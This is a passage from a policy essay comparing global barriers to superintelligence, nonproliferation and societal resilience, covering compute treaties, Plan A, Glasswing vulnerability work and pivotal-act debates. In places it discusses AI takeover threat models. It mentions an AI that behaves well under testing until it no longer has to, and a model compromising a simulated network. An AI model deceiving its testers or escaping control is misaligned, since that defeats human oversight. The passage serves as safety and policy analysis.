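Bostrom gives a more general argument for worldwide barriers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one mainly by luck, and we couldn't put it back if we did, because people can't un-invent things.

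His best-known example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. No government can keep these things away from people, and among billions of people a few will always want to cause mass destruction.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve serious coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

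A lone researcher who could build a superintelligence at home would be much like a person who could easily make a nuclear weapon. Bostrom's remedy for that case is extremely effective policing that stops people before they act. A race between states or large companies would call for better global governance instead. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that the remedies could be unpleasant. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can intervene in time.

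People who want a barrier against superintelligence usually hope it won't require watching everybody. As long as training a dangerous AI takes thousands of specialised chips, governments can watch the chips instead.

### How the proposed agreement would work

The MIRI proposal has the US and China lead a coalition that most other countries would eventually join, some for shared benefits and others under pressure of sanctions. The proposal's central rule limits the compute anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

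| Compute used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Needs neither |

The agreement's upper limit would ban new training runs on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, these took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, respectively. People could keep using existing models. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities and because better methods will make models trained at the limit more capable. The parties could change the limits later.

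To enforce the limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the data centres to check that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do much of this checking.

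If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about half its peak rate at low precision, then 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slow enough to be a real obstacle. But they would need only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so anyone with a permitted cluster could secretly do training that requires approval. And if someone found a way to train one model across 100 such clusters without losing speed, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would also take about a week.

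Limits on compute would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less of it. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that advances general AI capabilities or that would make the agreement harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, and at that pace ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only known methods, since a new method would suggest that somebody had broken the ban.

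If a country outside the agreement worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The conditions for ending the restrictions would include years of success in alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods worked. Meeting them could take decades.

The proposal's supporters concede that the world would forgo useful AI, investors would lose money, the US would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think that a company or government in sole control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages.

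How much a delay is worth also depends on what people do with it. In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists "capability restraint" alongside two other abilities, making AI safer and judging how much risk a given step involves. Restraint is useful mostly because it gives the other two time to improve. Waiting also leaves people exposed to other disasters that advanced AI could have prevented. If those disasters carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe per year, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.2 percentage points, even before counting the lost benefits.

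Governments that joined the agreement could also come to accept the rebuilding argument. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project is about to succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that no longer trusted the inspections would then reason just as the companies do now.

### How governments could lose the option

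An agreement that would work today might not work in five years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett is also at MIRI and assumes an agreement like the one above. The ratings are judgements, and the paper does not estimate how likely each development is.

| What goes wrong | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
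|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Developers learn to evade chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need much less training compute | Training spreads over many small clusters; research bans fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; an autonomous one gets loose | | |
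| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will enforce the rules |

All three dangers in the row for models are in the first column because running a model is much easier than training it. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run a copy. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch every small cluster that could run it. They still have to do this after the model is deleted, because its owner can't prove that no copy is left.

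Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, as any model that could cause catastrophic harm itself, do much of the work of developing such a model, or be modified to do either. By this definition, a barrier might already be too late when the first superintelligence appears, because weaker systems that can automate AI research would have come before it. If somebody destroyed the first superintelligence and the world then tried to prevent a second, the weaker models that helped to build the first might still exist, which would make prevention harder.

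The two entries about methods in the first column are nearly irreversible because people can't unlearn an algorithm. Barnett worries about new approaches such as inference scaling, which makes a model more capable by running it longer on each problem. A limit on training compute doesn't prevent this.

Most of the political problems look easier to reverse. States that refuse inspections today might accept them after a frightening incident, and Barnett notes that the US and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But by the time an incident persuades governments, a technical change may have made restraint impossible. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, so Barnett recommends modest steps now. Governments could trace existing chips, keep chip-making equipment in few countries, and encourage small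 buyers to rent computing power from large data centres rather than own it. These steps wouldn't stop AI development, so they are easier to accept for people who are unsure whether a halt will ever be necessary.

### Checking that the research has stopped

Inspectors can count chips, but research leaves much less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

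Some facts would make a worldwide ban easier to enforce. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need a large computing cluster to test them. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to monitor. Most researchers and investors would also obey the law. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

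Under this guess, if the rate of success fell in proportion to effort, the model's combined rate would drop from 0.5 to between 0.005 and 0.05 per year. The chance of a superintelligence within 30 years would then be between 14% and 78%. These figures are not forecasts, since chip controls should lower them and better algorithms would raise them. But they suggest that a law nearly everyone obeys may still not be enough for a barrier that has to last decades.

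Scher describes 28 ways of checking compliance or making violations less likely. Governments could start on several of them right away, including rewards and protection for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, ordinary intelligence work, and signed statements from several employees of each company. There are precedents for checking compliance. The US has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in a member state at short notice, though no state has ever used this right. Methods that check what chips are doing still need considerable development.

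One of the more promising ideas is to have inspectors review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips, but it would want thousands of chips to make full use of it. With inspections in place, it would have to reveal its discovery or do without the large clusters.

This doesn't help against a government with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The problem would get worse as AI takes over research. At present a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, and somebody may notice when the experts disappear from their jobs. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only the chips.

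### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, published *AI 2040*, a different plan for a worldwide barrier. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The group wants a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026), with several companies in several countries moving slowly towards superintelligence.

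The plan uses the same basic measures as the MIRI agreement. Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains them in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to sites that both sides can audit. Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that a rival hides the other 1.5% and trains the most dangerous AI it can, and calculates that the rival would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

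The two plans then diverge. MIRI wants capabilities to stop advancing, whereas Plan A lets them rise under a ceiling that the two countries raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Companies then run enormous numbers of AIs at that level in secure data centres, where the AIs work on alignment and other problems. Developers also have to publish their research methods, so that no company or country gets far ahead and outsiders can spot dangerous practices.

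The main argument against stopping altogether is that no agreement is likely to last. Alexander's example is New START, the nuclear treaty between the US and Russia, which ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. If a pause will break down anyway, the world should use it to learn how to align a superintelligence. Hidden projects and better algorithms also limit how long a pause can last.

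Soares would rather shut the work down. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes comments in which he calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

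The group behind the plan, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, does not think it is likely or safe. They give it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. In the scenario, nothing important happens until the US and China make a deal, but Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about that order. He told Lawfare in August that serious American regulation should probably come first, because a deal is more likely once the US has begun to regulate. He thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the US would slow China too. If so, the six months that Scher and colleagues allow for a US pause could be an underestimate.

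Another complaint, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan describes in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing and destroy each other's chips, but has no actual procedures for making decisions. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines that, under the plan, an Indian company could publish a vague paper about a training dataset, and academics could notice that its model seems subtly smarter. The understaffed American regulator would take weeks to raise the matter, and by then companies in Europe and the US would have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that rules about algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two, but has much more faith in governments' ability to control physical things such as chips and factories.

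### What builds up during a pause

Tom Davidson makes a more fundamental objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He agrees that AI progress will have to slow down at some point, but he worries about what would happen if the deal collapsed. Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building data centres. If the deal broke down, AI systems could use all the accumulated chips, the "dry tinder" of the title, to improve their successors very quickly in an intelligence explosion.

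Davidson takes his numbers from the plan's own authors. They estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute grows by a factor of C during the pause, the speed-up is therefore

5^(log₁₀ C).

In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute by 2033, which gives a speed-up of 5², or 25. By 2040 it has about 10,000 times as much, which gives 5⁴, or about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

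Unused methods build up as well. Under the plan, companies publish their algorithms and governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A defector would have a list of banned improvements and could adopt them all at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try. Each might fear that another was about to do so, which would give it a reason to move first. So a pause meant to reduce the pressure to race could make a race much more abrupt.

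Kokotajlo accepts that more compute would make a renewed race faster, and the plan already includes a way to reverse the build-up. The US would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the US. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. If either side cheated, both would lose their new data centres and return to roughly where they had been before the deal.

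Davidson doubts that this would work. The victim might need days to notice the cheating and destroy the chips, by which time the explosion could be over. The cheater could also copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere before the attack. He is most concerned that the victim would choose not to attack. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds its fire because the other would fire back. China would likewise have reason not to destroy American data centres, since the US would then destroy China's. The exchange would also weaken China relative to the US. Both countries would be left with only the chips they had stored from before the deal, so China would go from about half as much compute as the US to about a tenth.

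Several people have replied to the objection. One, commenting under the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, points out that some steps take time no matter how many chips are available, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. This seems right, and it makes a large difference to the most extreme figures. Suppose that two months of a year-long explosion consist of waiting that more compute can't shorten. With a speed-up of 25, the other ten months shrink to 12 days and the whole explosion takes about two and a half months. With a speed-up of 600, it still takes two months, though that is much less than a year.

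*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed matters most. If researchers learn a lot about alignment during the pause, a fast intelligence explosion in 2040 could be safer than a slow one in 2030. This is plausible, but the pause would have to last long enough. A deal that collapsed after three years might leave the world with 100 times the compute and little new understanding.

Davidson grants that the objection matters less to pessimists. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't make things much worse, but if the risk without a deal is 10%, partly because a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion, then building up chips could make things a lot worse. He tentatively prefers the reverse of Plan A, which is to ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out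 to be safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and that developers may find large models which reason in readable text easier to align than smaller, more efficient ones.

A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes going further. The US, China and their allies would destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and would disperse the engineers. The commenter expects that if the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and could negotiate a new deal in that time. Someone replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous if nobody else had advanced AI. The MIRI agreement falls between Plan A and the commenter's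 proposal. It keeps existing chips in use, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might therefore move quickly. They say that decommissioning the chips and their supply chain could delay such a country by a decade or more.

### A first AI strong enough to stop the rest

Governments could impose such a barrier, and some people have suggested that the first superintelligence should also be a barrier by preventing anyone from building another.

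It would have to do this deliberately, because being safe means only that it doesn't harm people itself, and a less careful rival could still build a dangerous system a year later. Suppose that ten developers build superintelligence, and that each system independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if the first turns out well, the chance that the other nine all do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The first developer could improve these odds by sharing its methods or using its system to defend everyone else. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough, because some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be far cheaper to use than to stop. Alexander's Plan C leaves the same problem unsolved, because the safe system would still have to do something about the less careful companies.

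Bostrom's term for a world that could reliably block a second system is a "singleton". *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent AI. A singleton need not be good, and a bad one could be permanent, because the power that let it block a second AI would also let it stop its opponents.

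Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act" is narrower, because the AI would not have to govern the world afterward, as a singleton would. In *AGI Ruin* it means a single large task that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. The developer would use the first powerful AI to carry it out, while few others had one. His usual example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips used for AI, though he says he would not actually recommend this. But Yudkowsky thinks that any AI strong enough for such a task is too strong to be safe unless its developers have solved alignment, and that no weaker act would be enough. For example, a harmless system that only answered questions would leave everyone else free to build a dangerous one.

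In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to any plan for one team to use its AI to shut down all the other projects by force, even without violence. He argues that having such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other developers and governments will reasonably see the team as a threat, and they may hurry or fight back. The team will also have trouble trusting its own members, since it has recruited people who are willing to impose their will on the world. Critch thinks people who make the usual argument conclude too quickly that, because someone must prevent dangerous AI, one team must do it alone. In *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* (2022), he suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many separate acts.

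Critch's point about other developers is hard to answer. A laboratory that plans to disable its rivals gives each of them a reason to build a very powerful AI first, which makes the race worse for everyone, including the laboratory. Someone who thinks governments will never agree in time could reply that a dangerous plan is better than none, but the plan works only if the team can align a very powerful AI on the first serious attempt, and Yudkowsky himself is deeply pessimistic about that. He and Soares now argue for an international treaty.

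Plan A would end with something close to a singleton, but one created by agreement. Around 2040, once governments were confident that their AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons and the enforcement of the deal, while people would continue to decide ordinary policy. Alexander's reason is that the remaining dangers by then would come mostly from people, who might cheat or start a war. Critch's worry about a team acting alone would not apply, but the difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares raise would, because the governments would need to be right that the AIs were aligned before handing over control.

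## The view that the capability will spread and society must prepare

If other people will soon build a powerful AI despite any barrier, governments might do better to prepare for a world in which many people have one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They reject most nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people or groups can obtain a dangerous capability, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models.

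The argument for preparing society is mainly about misuse, such as criminals or terrorists using AI to break into computers or make biological weapons. It is harder to apply to a superintelligence that acts against everyone, including the people who built it.

### Why prevention might fail

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and that a state or a rich company can easily afford to train a leading model. As the cost falls, smaller groups can do so too. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took an estimated $4.6 million or more of compute to train in 2020. Two years later, another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of capability therefore applies to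 more and smaller developers over time, and might one day have to cover individual citizens.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Keeping these weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but enforcement was partly feasible because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that if nonproliferation gains only a few months, preparing for the spread is the urgent priority.

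Supporters of the MIRI agreement would answer that specialised chips are such a bottleneck. Chips do limit who can train a leading model, but a finished model runs on far fewer of them, so chip controls do little to keep a published model from people who want to misuse it.

Relying on a barrier can also make things worse when it fails. A leak of weights or a cheaper training method could suddenly defeat it, and a society that had counted on it would have few other defences. Nonproliferation also leaves the market to a handful of models, so a flaw in one affects everyone who uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that it became a common target for worms.

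They doubt that developers can solve the problem by training models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The model can't distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal a password, because the difference depends on what the criminal does with the email. But email filters, browser warnings and staff training can work no matter who or what wrote the message.

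### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. The frontier consists of the best models at any given time, which keep getting more expensive to train, so only a few developers need watching. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to achieve. The first model that has it may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a similar model may run on a laptop's gaming chip.

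Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widespread an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do, and ends when models that can do it are cheap and common. If experts see a capability coming six months before any model has it, and open-weight models gain it eight months after the first model does, the buffer is 14 months. Toner supports both better forecasting, which would start the buffer earlier, and holding back open-weight releases, which would end it later.

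The buffer is useful only if people prepare during it. Toner suggests preparing for cyberattacks by helping infrastructure operators improve their security, building defensive tools with the newest models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and getting ready to produce vaccines quickly. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

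Bernardi and colleagues call such measures adaptation and sort them by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage after it has succeeded. Their examples of harmful use include spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a message to deceive a particular person.

| | Spear phishing against a company | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
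|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Detect intrusions better; agree with other countries on bringing attackers to justice |
| Defend | Train staff; flag suspicious emails; let few people open sensitive files | Use AI in defence; share information about threats |
| Remedy | Keep some false documents on the server to mislead whoever steals them | Keep backup systems; plan rapid repairs; compensate victims |

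The layers can work well together even if none of them is very good. If avoidance stops half of all attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from each attempt that succeeds, the total damage falls by 95%.

Somebody has to build the layers, though. Bernardi and colleagues note that pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people took more care. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little about AI so far. The executive branch can restrict a few AI companies by itself, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government is not known for managing well. This reliance on government seems a serious weakness, because a policy that would work if governments carried it out competently may be a poor choice if they won't.

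### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue instead for keeping AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. As Toner sets out the reasoning, better AI could help such people attack infrastructure or release new biological weapons, some of them would certainly try, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. Toner accepts all of this but not the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can deal with the threat.

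Their programme has three parts.

| Measure | What it delays | For whom | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security: track advanced chips and restrict their spread | Training a dangerous model, or running one on a large scale | Groups that can't buy chips openly | Better methods, which reduce the number of chips needed |
| Weight security: guard the files of dangerous models | Getting a finished model without training one | Thieves and disloyal employees | Another developer publishing an equivalent |
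| Safeguards: make models refuse to help with attacks | Using a model that is already on offer | Customers with bad intentions | Tricks that get around the safeguards; anyone with the weights can remove them |

None of this is a plan for keeping superintelligence from rival states, against which Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of sabotage.

The two sides partly agree, because the critics also want some delay. Toner favours keeping new models private for a while, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The critics object to indefinite restrictions, because these would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner finds that many people who publicly argue for nonproliferation really mean a delay of a year or two.

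Even a temporary delay can help a lot. Suppose a model that could help a novice make a pathogen will be common in one year, but getting every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders will take three. That leaves two years of exposure, and a restriction that delayed the model's spread by a year would halve it. The restriction helps even though it will eventually fail, as long as people keep working on screening in the meantime.

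### Project Glasswing

An AI that finds flaws in software is a good test of both approaches, because attackers can use the flaws to break in and developers can repair them. A government relying on nonproliferation would have the model's owner guard the weights and screen customers, and would try to stop anyone else from training an equivalent model. A government relying on resilience would try to get as many flaws as possible repaired before equivalent models spread.

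In 2026 Anthropic did some of each with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave early access to organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It held back a general release because, according to its May update *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

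About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as a weaker Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also far exceeded the trend that British government testers had projected.

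So defenders probably had a buffer of several months to a year, which they used unevenly. Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, and reported them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic updated them in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
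|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers released about 100 patches a month over this period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The estimate is crude because some reports are mistaken, some flaws aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Clearing the backlog also wouldn't protect people who don't install the patches.

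VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher figure, of just 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's own data and finds the reading unfair. The 217 are only the entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger, while most of the 37,966 are candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. Nor do any of these totals include flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The public record therefore leaves out the organisations best able to use a head start. (VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data.)

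Handling security reports does burden volunteers, however. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as minor. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, describes how the body that handles security reports for many JavaScript projects stopped work for almost three weeks in September. The break, during which no emergency occurred, was partly meant to show volunteers that it is fine to take time off.

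VulnCheck counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting only two. That could mean the patches arrived in time, the flaws were never very useful to attackers, or nobody noticed the attacks. Defenders also have less time to install a patch than they used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A new patch is one such clue, and it may help attackers target anyone who has not yet installed it.

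Glasswing is fairly good evidence that well-staffed companies can use a head start, but much weaker evidence that hospitals, schools and volunteer projects can. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want governments to pay for similar testing in places that lack security staff. Patching most of the flaws may not be enough. If a hospital's network has 20 serious flaws and each has an independent 90% chance of being fixed in time, the chance that all 20 are fixed in time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

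An attacker who gets in through a remaining flaw still has to move through the network without being caught, so defenders also want monitoring and backups. British testers found that Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, but The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The test therefore doesn't show how well it would do against a well-defended network.

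### Harms that no defence could absorb

A country can recover from a wave of phishing, or even a long blackout, and prepare better for the next one, so its defences can fail fairly often and still be worthwhile. This stops being true if a single later system could overpower every defence at once. Suppose that 50 groups eventually build a superintelligence, and that each system independently has a 1% chance of overpowering every defence. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Stopping 99% of ordinary attacks would be excellent, but the same success rate here would leave a large risk of a disaster that nobody could remedy.

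Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. She writes that people have a lot of experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than themselves. She is also pessimistic about society's ability to adapt if several new threats arrive within a few years.

If someone destroyed the first superintelligence, the time before someone built a second would be an adaptation buffer. Defenders could close any security holes the first one had used and plan for another attack of the same kind. But preparing would still be difficult, because the second system could think of attacks they had not and might be more capable than the first.

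Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming. They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, as a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero and that research could help to settle the question. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some as quickly as possible, for example, nobody would trust it to run a factory. An AI that only pretended to be safe would be harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Defences against human attackers would also provide some protection against a misaligned AI, which might have to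 break into the same computers.

This is a good reply to worries about a system that makes obvious mistakes, but it is less convincing for one that can detect when people are testing it and behaves well until it no longer has to. The danger could also come before anyone outside the developer can try the system. Lawfare similarly criticizes rules that apply only when a company releases a model, since some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally.

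The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face fits both views. People discovered it before it did much damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of an early failure, but that does not show Amodei is wrong to worry about a more capable swarm.

By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were giving more attention to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still believe that how quickly AI affects society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

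Those results are a reason to doubt that AI can already do all of AI research. They are weaker evidence against AI speeding up that research, because much of it involves tasks with checkable answers, where Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress has been rapid. The argument about slow institutions also has a gap, because Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can do damage without waiting for institutions to adopt AI, and the same would be true of a superintelligence acting against people.

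Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AI as Normal Technology* that nonproliferation might be necessary if AI becomes superintelligent. They separate measures that would help in any case, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known threats, from those that could backfire. Open-weight releases and more competition between developers are in the second group because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

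Changing course may be difficult because a government can cancel a subsidy or rewrite a regulation, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. People who think superintelligence may be only a few years away can therefore support most of the resilience programme and still oppose publishing the weights of the strongest models.

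## The view that nothing makes building it inevitable

Some writers reject the idea that others will build a powerful AI whatever happens, which underlies the plans to build first, restrain everyone or prepare for the spread. They treat "someone will build it" as a prediction about what investors, engineers and governments will choose, and point out that those people could choose differently. They doubt premise 3 (that enough people will keep wanting to build a superintelligence), premise 4 (that nothing lasting can stop them), or both.

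In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* quotes the remark and argues instead that technology results from deliberate human choices.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that people pursue hardly any of the technologies they could. Some are worthless to everyone, and Grace includes among these a superintelligence that would probably kill its owners. But people also leave valuable technologies undeveloped for a long time. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. No one was trying to delay penicillin, so Grace takes the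 gap as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think.

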